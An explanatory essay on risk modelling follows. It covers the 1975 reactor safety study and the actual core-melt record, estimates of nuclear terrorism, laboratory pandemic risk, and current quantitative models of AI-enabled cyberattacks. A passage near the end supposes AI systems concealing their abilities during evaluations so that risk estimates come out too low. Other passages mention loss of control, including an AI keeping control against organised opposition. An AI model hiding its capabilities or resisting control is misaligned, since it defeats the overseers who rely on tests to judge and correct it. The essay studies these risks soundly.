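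Rasmussen's team got a much lower figure by studying how a reactor could lose its cooling. A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. The team drew event trees for faults such as a broken pipe, and a fault tree for each safety system. They had data on how often pumps, pipes and valves failed and how often operators and maintenance workers made mistakes, so they could estimate how often a whole system would fail even if no such system ever had.

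Adding up the paths gave a probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, 300 times lower than the upper bound from the record. The entire reduction depended on the component data and the trees. At that rate, the 100 reactors the team expected to be running by about 1980 would have one core melt every 200 years.

The team estimated that its accident probabilities could be five times too high or too low, which put the chance of a core melt between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. To estimate deaths, it combined possible radioactive releases with weather records and census data in 140,000 ways. It concluded that an accident at one of the 100 plants would kill at least a thousand people about once in a million years, as often as a meteorite striking an American population centre would.

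In the summary, the team conceded that it could not prove the study had included every accident, but thought it unlikely that it had missed anything that would significantly change the total. Its best argument was that a large release of radioactivity could happen only if fuel melted, and that engineers understood the physical conditions that could melt it. Analysts could therefore work backward from melted fuel, which narrowed the search for missing paths, although many different failures could still cause the fuel to melt.

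The team also warned against multiplying its rate by 1,000 to predict accidents in the year 2000, when it supposed the United States might have 1,000 reactors. It expected later reactors to be safer, as later cars and aircraft had been. The warning was reasonable, but it meant that a future accident rate would not be a straightforward test of the original estimate.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

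Officials presented the results more confidently than the data justified. In 1974 Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Poker odds can be calculated exactly, but Rasmussen's team had studied only two reactors and had to estimate many of its inputs.

After complaints from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had regulated reactors since 1975, appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Their report appeared in September 1978. According to Bartel, they endorsed the use of event trees and fault trees and thought the study had made reactor safety a more rational subject, but found that it had considerably understated its uncertainties. Its model of how radioactivity spreads was doubtful, its assumptions about evacuation were optimistic,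 and it had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error. It had considered only reactors running at full power.

Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, writes in his account *The Reactor Safety Study* that Lewis's group called some of the study's calculations "indefensible" and criticised its executive summary for its "soothing tones". In January 1979 the commission withdrew its support for that summary and told its staff not to use the study's absolute figures uncritically. Lewis had told the commissioners that the uncertainties were too large for him to learn anything useful from the study about the overall risk of civilian reactors.

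Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Pumps in its secondary cooling system failed, and the backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed. Operators misunderstood what was happening and shut down pumps that the reactor needed.

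Rasmussen's team had identified this kind of accident as a major danger. It found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which safety engineers had concentrated on. It also identified operator error as an important cause of core melts, although Lewis's group thought the team had handled human error badly. The team also predicted that the containment building would usually limit the harm outside the plant, and the accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation.

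The team did not predict the exact sequence, and its trees had no path in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps they needed. The pressurised-water reactor it had analysed also came from a different manufacturer and had different steam generators. The trees were therefore more useful for finding where to look for danger than for listing every way an accident could unfold.

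A single accident gave engineers little information about the overall rate and was not strong evidence against the estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, there was a 17% chance of at least one core melt in the first 3,840 reactor-years of American light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. The accident had a large effect on policy because it happened soon after the commission had distanced itself from the study, and because it closely matched the study's warnings.

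### How many cores have melted

The accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 gave critics more data. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) counted four core-melt accidents in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011, including one in 1967 at a reactor near Dumfries in Scotland. They treated Fukushima's three meltdowns as one accident. Their estimated rate is 1 in 3,700 per reactor-year, about five times the 1975 estimate, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 13,500 to 1 in 1,400.

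The Poisson distribution shows how surprising four accidents would be. If λ accidents are expected on average, the probability of exactly x is

P(x) = e^(−λ) · λ^x / x!

At the central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents over the whole period is 0.74, and the chance of four or more is 0.7%. At 1 in 4,000, the top of the range that Rasmussen's team gave, the expected number is 3.7, and four accidents would be unsurprising. The worldwide record is therefore strong evidence against the central estimate but is consistent with the top of the range.

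That comparison is not entirely fair to Rasmussen's team, which studied only American water-cooled reactors. The Dumfries reactor was gas-cooled, and Chernobyl used a Soviet design the team had not considered. The rate also depends on which accidents and reactors the analyst includes. Siu and colleagues' guide for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares estimates, including some by Thomas Cochran and Jan Kaiser.

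| Analyst | Reactors counted | Accidents | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | All that had ever supplied a grid, including experimental ones | 11 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Cochran, 2012 | Power reactors worldwide, without the doubtful cases | 6 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Rose and Sweeting | Power reactors worldwide, with Fukushima counted once | 4 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Kaiser, 2012 | Power reactors worldwide, serious accidents only | 3 | 1 in 5,000 |
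| Siu and colleagues' American data | Light-water reactors in the United States | 1 | 1 in 3,840 |

The highest rate in the table is about four times the lowest. Siu and colleagues object that reactors differ too much to share one rate (in statistical terms, they are not exchangeable), and this objection applies to every worldwide figure. In detailed models of American boiling-water reactors, rates of core damage differ by a factor of about twenty from plant to plant. Operators have also changed their plants in response to accidents and to the models. The regulator therefore bases decisions about a particular plant on a model of that plant instead of the world average.

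This is a good objection to using the world average for one reactor, but a weaker one to using it for the whole fleet. If accidents are independent, the expected number in a year is the sum of every reactor's rate, however much the rates differ. Dividing the observed number by reactor-years therefore estimates the average rate, even if no reactor has exactly that rate. The changes over time are a more serious problem, because the average includes reactors that have closed or that operators have since improved.

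Siu and colleagues accept that analysts should re-examine their models when the results differ greatly from the statistics. For 61 American reactors, recent models gave an average core-melt probability of about 1 in 20,000, the same as the 1975 figure. That average falls within the range implied by the American accident record, about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250, but the record includes only one core melt, which is too few to confirm it.

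*WASH-1400* (1981), an earlier comparison in *Nuclear Technology*, argued that the 1975 estimate could be too low by at most a factor of four. Its broadest dataset included US Navy reactors, which are only loosely comparable with commercial ones. Rose and Sweeting's later interval allows for a larger error, anywhere from 1.5 to 14 times, although it covers a different group of reactors.

More years of operation could reduce the disagreement. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, 443 reactors should have about three core melts in 25 years, with a 5% chance of none. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number is 0.55, with a 57% chance of none. Twenty-five years without a core melt would therefore favour the lower rate by about 11 to 1, but it would not show whether that rate had been right all along or reactors had become safer.

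### Two estimates of nuclear terrorism

Two analysts estimated the probability of nuclear terrorism by dividing an attack into steps, and they got very different answers. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard University, considered how many groups might try to get nuclear material and how often each would try. A group could steal the material without inside help, recruit an insider, buy it on the black market or receive it from a state. The group would then have to make a working bomb and deliver it to a target. One set of inputs that Bunn considered plausible gave a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years.

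The political scientist John Mueller examined a single route to nuclear terrorism in much more detail in *Atomic Obsession* (2010). The terrorists would need corrupt insiders who did not betray them, and would have to move the stolen uranium across unfamiliar territory while the authorities searched for it. They would then have to recruit skilled technicians, run a secret workshop, build a bomb, take it to the target and set it off. Mueller listed about twenty obstacles. If the terrorists had an even chance of overcoming each one, their chance of overcoming all twenty would be about one in a million. If they had a one in three chance at each, their overall chance would be about one in 3.5 billion.

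Bunn's estimate is higher partly because it covers a decade, while Mueller's covers a single attempt. Ten attempts over a decade would raise Mueller's one in a million to about one in 100,000, and a hundred would raise it to about one in 10,000. Bunn's 29% is still nearly 3,000 times higher than the figure for a hundred attempts, so the number of attempts explains only a small part of the gap.

Most of the gap comes from acquiring, building and delivering the bomb. Bunn's result is equivalent to an annual chance of 3.4%. If terrorists made one attempt a year, each attempt would need a 3.4% chance of success, which is about the chance of passing five stages at 50% each. They would need an 84% chance at each of Mueller's twenty obstacles to have the same overall chance. A person could find 50% reasonable both for a broad stage and for each smaller obstacle within it, even though those answers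 are inconsistent.

For example, suppose that a group with enough uranium has a 40% chance of building a working bomb, and that this stage consists of five of the smaller obstacles, all equally difficult. The group must have about an 83% chance of overcoming each one. If the chance at each were 50%, the chance of building the bomb would fall to about 3%. An analyst who found both the 40% and the 50% plausible would have to decide which to keep, and the chain rule doesn't show which is more accurate.

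Mueller's even odds are probably too low for the later obstacles. A group that has corrupted insiders and moved uranium past the police has shown that it has skill, money and discipline, which would also help it run a workshop. Groups may also find ways around some obstacles. But Mueller's list is a useful check on a short model like Bunn's, because it is easy to overlook behind a label such as "builds a bomb" how many people must cooperate for months without attracting attention or making a serious mistake.

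History is little help in choosing between them. Two groups, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, are known to have sought nuclear weapons, and both failed. Even if the two attempts were comparable and independent, two failures would only put the 95% upper bound on the chance of success per attempt at 78%. Police have seized small amounts of stolen uranium and plutonium, but the number of thefts they missed is unknown.

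The absence of an attack since 2006 is also weak evidence. If the risk had stayed at Bunn's 29% per decade, the chance of two decades without an attack would have been 0.71², or about 50%. On Mueller's figures it would have been almost 100%. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two estimates should now favour Mueller's by only two to one. It would take about five more decades without an attack for those odds to exceed ten to one.

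### Pandemics from a laboratory

In 2012 two groups of scientists reported that they had adapted avian influenza to spread between mammals. One group worked at Erasmus MC, a medical centre in Rotterdam, under the virologist Ron Fouchier. Such experiments could show which changes make a virus dangerous, but they could also start a pandemic if a laboratory worker became infected. In 2014 the White House ordered a pause in this kind of research.

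Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, started from American records for 2004 to 2010, which showed four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. Dividing these by 2,044 laboratory-years gives about 0.2% per laboratory-year, but the true rate at level 3 was higher because that total also includes laboratories at other levels. They then used a range of 5% to 60% for the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic. According to the summary in *Gain-of-Function Research*, this gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

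The infection rate came from accident data, but the range for onward spread came from studies of how influenza spreads through a population. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, noted that two other studies gave ranges of 5–15% and 1–30%. Both overlap the range Lipsitch and Inglesby used, but all three ranges depend on models rather than counts of pandemics that began in laboratories.

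In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier argued that a general rate did not apply to his laboratory. His staff handled infected animals inside airtight cabinets, worked in pairs and received a vaccine against the virus. Anyone who might have been exposed would take an antiviral drug and go into quarantine. He also pointed out that none of the infections in the American records involved a virus. He therefore started with an infection rate below 1 in 70,000 per person with laboratory access per year, and reduced it step by step.

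Lipsitch and Inglesby made a second per-worker estimate. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about a 1% chance of infection per worker-year of roughly 2,000 hours. With the same 5–60% chance of onward spread, this gave a 0.05–0.6% chance of a pandemic per worker-year. Fouchier's final figures are about two billion times lower, and each step of his calculation contributes to the difference.

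| Step | Factor by which Fouchier's figure is lower | Basis for the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Initial infection rate | About 700 | Accident records, but for different laboratories and units of exposure |
| Cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Fouchier's assumption |
| Vaccination of staff | About 3 | Vaccine studies in the general population |
| Antiviral drug after exposure | 5 | Studies of influenza patients and contacts |
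| Less virus shed by an infected worker | 100 | Assumption informed by medical studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Data on ordinary social contacts, with an assumption that quarantine works |
| Virus adapted to ferrets instead of people | 2 | Judgement from animal experiments |

Fouchier estimated a chance of between 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ and 3 × 10⁻¹² per worker-year. For ten workers, even the higher figure implies one such accident every 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. The four factors that rest mainly on assumptions multiply to 200,000. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how much the cabinets and working practices reduced infections, but he considered his factor of ten conservative.

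His starting rate is also lower than the data can establish. With no viral infections in 70,000 person-years, the 95% upper bound is 3 in 70,000, not 1 in 70,000. Only some of those people worked with viruses, so the correct denominator is smaller. In *Reply to “Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) preferred the NIAID rate because it measured time spent in the laboratory, whereas someone with permission to enter might seldom do so. But that rate is based on only three infections, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.8% per worker-year.

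Lipsitch and Inglesby added that workers in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan had been accidentally infected, and that laboratories commonly fail to report infections. Those cases are a reason not to treat an American record without viral infections as typical of the world, but they do not establish how often infections happen in a laboratory with Fouchier's precautions.

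A more basic problem is that Fouchier's precautions can fail together, because the drug and the quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If every exposure is noticed, the two measures reduce the risk by a factor of 5 × 100, or 500. If 10% of exposures go unnoticed, the measures do nothing in those cases, and the overall reduction is only about tenfold. Fouchier argued that monitoring equipment and inspections made an unnoticed exposure unlikely, but his estimate of once in 33 billion years requires it to be extremely unlikely.

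Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's proposed correction for the chance that an analysis is flawed would have a similar effect. If there were a 1% chance that Fouchier's calculation was badly wrong, and the risk in that case were one in a million a year, the total risk would be about one in a hundred million a year. That is still small for one laboratory, but more than 300 times his highest figure.

Fouchier was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to one with unusual precautions, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had made the same argument about reactors. But its analysts could adjust a plant's estimate using failure rates for pumps and valves, whereas Fouchier had no comparable data for most of his precautions. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015), he complained that Klotz had not justified any other way of adjusting for biosafety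 measures, which he called "the key challenge in this debate", but the same objection applies to his own factors.

The US National Institutes of Health then paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific for a more detailed assessment. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports Gryphon's estimate that accidents in American research of this kind have a 0.002–0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year, a 50-fold range. Gryphon's figures cover many laboratories and more than one kind of virus, so they are not directly comparable with Fouchier's, but even at his highest rate it would take more than 600,000 laboratories like his to produce Gryphon's lowest figure.

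More calculation has not produced agreement. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, drew on their work at Gryphon to call for basic research on laboratory accidents. A 2023 editorial, *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, says the controversy "was never resolved" and that the Covid-19 pandemic revived it.

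### Why reactor analysts could correct their estimates

Reactor analysts could check the parts of their models long before there had been enough meltdowns to check the overall probability of one. A valve of a given type does much the same job in many plants, and it does not adapt to defeat the people who rely on it. Siu and colleagues consider it approximately valid to treat components as statistically interchangeable, or "exchangeable", but reject this assumption for whole plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that the failure rates in its models were generally consistent with operating experience. A similar comparison for whole safety systems found reasonable agreement for four of the five types tested and had too little data to judge the fifth.

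Some corrections lowered the risk estimates. Early analysts had relied on experts to judge how often events that could start an accident would happen, and later records showed that they were rarer than the experts had thought. Other corrections added paths to an accident that the first models had left out or treated too briefly. After the Browns Ferry fire, analysts built detailed models of how fires spread and damage equipment. A French study then found that core damage could be about as likely during shutdown or at low power as at full power, and American analysts extended their models to cover those conditions.

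The large number of reactors made these corrections possible. A fault that affects each reactor once in a thousand years will appear about four times a decade among 443 reactors. Operators also report faults that cause no harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor Program uses a plant model to estimate how likely each recorded incident was to end in core damage. If ten incidents each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the expected number of core-damage accidents would be 0.01, even if none occurred. The estimate still depends on the model, but each incident shows whether real failures follow the paths in the trees.

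Correcting the models did not always lead to prompt action. Rasmussen's team identified the loss of all electrical power as an important danger in 1975, but according to Bartel the American regulator did not issue a rule on it until 1988. At Fukushima in 2011, emergency power started after the earthquake but failed when the tsunami arrived. Analysts already knew that losing power could melt a core, but they could still underestimate how often a flood would cut off the main and backup supplies together.

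Analysts of nuclear terrorism have no similar way to test the parts of their models. Terrorists and police change their methods in response to one another, so a past success rate may not apply to the next attempt. There have been few serious attempts, and governments keep much of what they know about them secret. A foiled plot may show that security is good or that the plotters were incompetent, and public records seldom give enough detail to tell which.

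Laboratories are a more hopeful case because researchers can measure some of the components, such as whether a cabinet leaks or a vaccine produces antibodies. But *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites a count of only 14 laboratories doing this kind of work on avian influenza in 2017. Ten years without a pandemic from those laboratories would put the upper bound on the risk at 3/140, or about 2% per laboratory-year. Fouchier's figure and Lipsitch and Inglesby's are both far below that, so a decade without a pandemic would not show which is more accurate.

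Routine screening of laboratory workers could test the first step much sooner. If each of the 14 laboratories had ten workers, as Fouchier's did, the NIAID rate of 1% per worker-year would imply about four infections in three years, with about a 2% chance of none. Three years of reliable tests without an infection would therefore be strong evidence that these laboratories are safer than the NIAID rate suggests. The tests would provide much less evidence on whether an infected worker would start a pandemic, and Fouchier's assumptions about that step lower his estimate by a factor of 20,000.

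## What current AI risk models built from parts can show

In 2016 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, but nobody could calculate rates for its branches because there were no records of superintelligent systems. Several more recent models start from harms that already happen, such as cyberattacks, and estimate "uplift", the usual term for the factor by which AI raises their frequency, success or damage.

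Researchers at the organisation SaferAI have worked out a method of this kind in detail. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply four factors to estimate the expected harm from one type of attack:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An example with invented figures shows how small changes in the factors combine.

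| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 5% | 7.5% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Expected annual harm | $100 million | $506 million |

Each of the four factors has risen 1.5-fold, so the harm has risen about fivefold (1.5⁴). An analyst who tested only whether AI makes an attack more likely to succeed would have found a 50% rise.

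### How the method produces an estimate

Cyberattacks differ in who attacks, whom they target and how. Murray and colleagues list examples of each, which give 560 combinations. That is far too many to model, so they choose a few that have been common, are realistic, and are likely to benefit from AI. They concede that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, but think the bias may be acceptable for estimates that cover the next twelve months. Estimates of AI catastrophe usually cover decades, and new kinds of attack could matter much more over that time.

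The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of several steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there. The rules for choosing these steps avoid some of the mistakes in Nate Silver's forecast about Trump. Analysts leave out any step that an attack could succeed without, avoid listing the same obstacle twice, and stop dividing a step when an expert can estimate it better as a whole. For example, an expert may know roughly how often state hackers get into a network but not which route they take. A list of routes could omit some that the overall estimate already includes.

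The analysts then estimate what each factor would be without AI, using past frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and ask an expert to review the figures. In one test of this review, they secretly altered three of twelve probabilities, and the expert objected to all three. He could evidently spot errors of that size, but the test does not show that the other nine figures were right.

The analysts estimate the effect of AI using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do. They pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty and ask experts to suppose that each in turn is the hardest one a system can reliably solve. The experts might then estimate the probability that a criminal group with that system would develop a certain kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that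 the truth lies between them. They then discuss their answers as a group and revise them.

To save time, the analysts don't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. Making such a step certain to succeed would raise the overall success rate by at most 18%. The omission could still matter if an attack had several of these steps, because making four steps certain that each succeed 85% of the time would raise the overall rate by 92%.

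Finally, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible annual harms. Each round uses one person's answers for every factor, whereas the simulation in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* mixed different people's answers.

In the invented example, most of the "Without AI" column would come from past records and the "With AI" column would come from expert judgement, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to subjective figures still applies to the uplift. But judging how much AI changes a known quantity is a narrower task than estimating the whole risk from scratch.

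### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. It classifies attackers by the five levels in RAND's study of model theft, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5. In its results, "current AI" means the best systems available in October 2025.

| Attacker level | Attack | Estimated harm with current AI |
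|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraudulent emails to businesses | Largest rise |
| 2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Rise |
| 2 | Theft of passwords for resale | Rise |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails | Rise |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small business | Rise |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large business | Fall |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility | Rise |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure facility | Rise |
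| 5 | Espionage | Fall |

The estimates relied on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, of which the best system at the time solved 55%. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities, and the best system completed 12.5% of its tasks. Neither measures how well an AI system can deceive people, a gap the study acknowledges. Deception is central to fraudulent emails, where the study found the largest rise.

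The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, but only nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only the scenario of ransomware against small businesses. It had ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers was 50 estimates per person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by instructing the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of specialist. A human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

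No single factor explained most of the rises. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it mainly increased the success rate or the damage. It did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Estimated harm was generally even higher for AI systems that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

The two falls are weak evidence that AI hinders attackers. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates, which can lower an average even when the typical value rises. Suppose an attack without AI usually causes $1 million of damage but has a 10% chance of causing $20 million, for an average of $2.9 million. If an expert estimates that an attack with AI would always cause $1.5 million, the average falls by almost half even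 though the typical damage rises by half.

In the small-business scenario, human and simulated experts' estimates of probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, differed much more, with the simulated experts' figures up to 70% lower. If their figures for attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% lower, the estimated harm would be about 37 times lower. In the study, the two groups' estimates of the overall rise differed by more than a factor of ten in places.

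Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but the comparison suggests the results for the other eight scenarios could be too low. The method is also somewhat circular, a problem Jackson and colleagues raise about simulated experts in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 set the Cybench score that defined current AI, so the simulated experts were partly estimating the danger from their own abilities.

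Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they think the results may still help people compare risks and see which way each one is moving.

### What a baseline makes possible

Using a baseline keeps some errors from affecting the estimate of uplift. If the analyst in the invented example had missed half the criminal groups in both columns, the true harm would be twice the estimate in each, but AI would still have raised it fivefold. The uplift is easier to estimate than the total, as long as the errors change both columns by the same factor.

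This protection disappears when the harm has never occurred. In the cyberattack study, Murray and colleagues use the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody in this group attempts such attacks without AI, the baseline has zero attackers and zero attempts, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. The analyst then has to guess the number of attackers instead of estimating how much an existing number will grow.

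Loss of control has the same problem. The SaferAI method is meant to cover it eventually, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control has no baseline of harm without AI. An analyst could adapt the method to some steps on the path, such as an AI system using ordinary hacking techniques to break into a company. The step in which the system keeps control against organised opposition would still have no precedent.

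Very large cyberattacks fall between these cases, because smaller ones are common. Suppose most successful attacks cause $1 million of damage, but one in 10,000 causes $50 billion. The rare attacks add $5 million to the average, five times as much as all the others combined. Experts who think mainly of ordinary attacks could easily miss most of the expected harm. Both SaferAI papers warn that their method probably handles such extremes badly, and recommend modelling them separately. An estimate of how AI affects ordinary ransomware is therefore weak evidence about a catastrophic cyberattack.

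Baselines will also become harder to measure. As criminals adopt AI, records of attacks without it will become scarcer, and Jackson and colleagues point out that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI was involved. They suggest that researchers may eventually be able to measure uplift only through experiments in which some participants use AI for a task and others do not.

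### Bands, networks and conditional forecasts

Other researchers doubt that anyone can put exact figures on AI risk. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that the methods used for reactors do not transfer easily to AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts and combine their failure rates, as engineers do with a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers. An AI system may also start to fail in new ways while it is running.

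Wisakanto and colleagues place each risk in broad bands of likelihood and severity, which can span a factor of ten. The assessor works systematically through the AI system's abilities, its knowledge, the means of action available to it and the parts of society it could affect, and traces paths forward from the system and backward from possible harms, which should reduce the number of missed paths. The result is a report card with the reasons and assumptions behind each rating.

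Murray and colleagues report that the framework suggests a short chain for estimating likelihood:

P(harm) = P(ability exists) · P(misuse | ability exists) · P(harm | misuse)

If each of these probabilities lay between 1% and 10%, the result could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. This range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure would, but it makes moderate changes hard to detect. A fivefold rise in harm would move a risk up by one band at most, and sometimes not at all. Bands are more useful for deciding which risks deserve attention than for measuring how much a new AI system has added to one of them.

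Earlier in 2026, Jackson and some of the same co-authors proposed a different approach, which uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold. Crossing it could trigger a response such as a compulsory audit or a pause in deployment. In a Bayesian network, arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. An attacker's skill can have an arrow to each step of an attack, so the network directly represents the dependence between the steps. SaferAI also uses a network for its calculations but follows particular attacks, whereas Jackson and her co-authors focus on the structure of the whole system, including its defences.

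Representing dependence requires many more numbers. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Few of these would come from past records, so experts would have to supply most of the rest. A standard network also has no loops, according to Jackson and colleagues. It therefore cannot directly represent a cycle in which attackers change their methods in response to better defences and the defences then change in response to the new methods.

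In a conditional forecast, people estimate how likely a harm would be if AI reached a stated level of ability. The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach for AI-enabled epidemics in 2025. Murray and colleagues describe similar work by Righetti and Halstead. One condition in that work was that AI would add ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. They then estimated how much this would raise the probability of a scenario such as an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist.

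A conditional forecast separates disagreement about what AI will be able to do from disagreement about the consequences. Suppose forecasters put the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic at 0.1% without a certain AI ability and 0.5% with it (invented figures). Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will have this ability next year should estimate a total risk of 0.18%, while someone who thinks the chance is 80% should estimate 0.42%. Tests of new AI systems could soon show which of them was right about the ability.

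The forecasts of the epidemic itself are much harder to check, because at 0.5% a year such an epidemic would happen on average once in 200 years. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on the risk. But thirty years without a deliberate epidemic would put that bound at about 10% a year, far above both invented figures.

### What the models leave out

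Twenty-two experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed the limitations of these models at a workshop. Jackson and colleagues published their conclusions in 2026. Murray and Wisakanto are among the co-authors, so much of the criticism comes from people who build the models.

Some researchers write that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. A model with five parameters has ten pairs of parameters that could be related, and one with ten has 45. Many of these pairs probably are related. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at hiding it too.

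Ignoring such connections can make the estimate of expected harm too low. Suppose AI is equally likely to double all four factors or to leave them all unchanged. The average uplift for each factor is 1.5, and multiplying the four averages gives about 5. But the true average uplift in harm is (1 + 2⁴)/2, or 8.5.

SaferAI's models allow for some dependence between steps, since each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and the benchmark score links the steps. But the models do not connect the success rate to the number of attackers, although more people will probably attempt an attack that is more likely to work. Murray and colleagues also describe an error that could affect every model that uses benchmark scores. If AI systems perform worse in tests than they can, either because the testers prepared them poorly or because the systems concealed their abilities, all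 the risk estimates will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure would matter more than any other parameter.

The models may also underestimate the risk because their lists of paths are incomplete. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may give only a lower bound. The SaferAI models are an example. Bayesian networks normally include a "leak", a small probability that an event occurs through a cause not on the list, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Their nine scenarios also cover only part of cybercrime.

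Some of SaferAI's other assumptions push its estimates up instead. In its cyberattack models, SaferAI assumes that attackers can use everything an AI system is capable of, whatever safeguards the developer has added. It also leaves out any new defences that companies might adopt in response. The results could be too high for the scenarios on the list even if they are too low for cybercrime as a whole, so they are not a guaranteed minimum.

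Even a reliable lower bound has limited use in setting policy. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. If a regulator wanted to keep the annual chance of such an event below 1%, a lower bound of 2% would show that the risk was too high, but a lower bound of 0.1% would not show that it was acceptable. To show that, the regulator would need an upper bound, which a model with missing paths cannot provide.

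In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that each combines probability estimates with fixed requirements for unacceptable events. They think AI should have both, but current AI systems are too opaque for developers to guarantee much about their behaviour. This leaves policymakers more dependent on probabilities for AI than for reactors, even though those for AI are less reliable.

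Nobody can validate the models against AI catastrophes, because none has occurred. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with flood models, which analysts can compare with records of past floods. If regulators waited for enough AI catastrophes to make the same comparison, it would defeat the models' purpose. But researchers can test some of the parts, much as reactor engineers tested valves long before there were enough meltdowns to estimate a rate. If a model assumes that AI doubles a novice's chance of completing a hacking task, researchers can test that assumption in an experiment.

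### Rankings, bottlenecks and disagreements

Jackson and colleagues argue that the models can be useful even if their totals are wrong. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage but agree that one protective measure would do more good than another. Comparing measures, finding the most important steps and locating disagreements all require less accuracy than estimating a total.

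A model can rank safety measures correctly even when its estimate of total harm is wrong. Suppose a model estimates $100 million of annual harm, of which one measure would prevent 40% and another 20%. If the true harm is ten times higher because the analyst undercounted attackers, the first measure still prevents twice as much as the second. But the total matters when deciding whether a measure is worth paying for. If the first measure costs $60 million a year, it would lose money according to the model, which estimates that it prevents $40 million of harm, but it would actually prevent $400 million.

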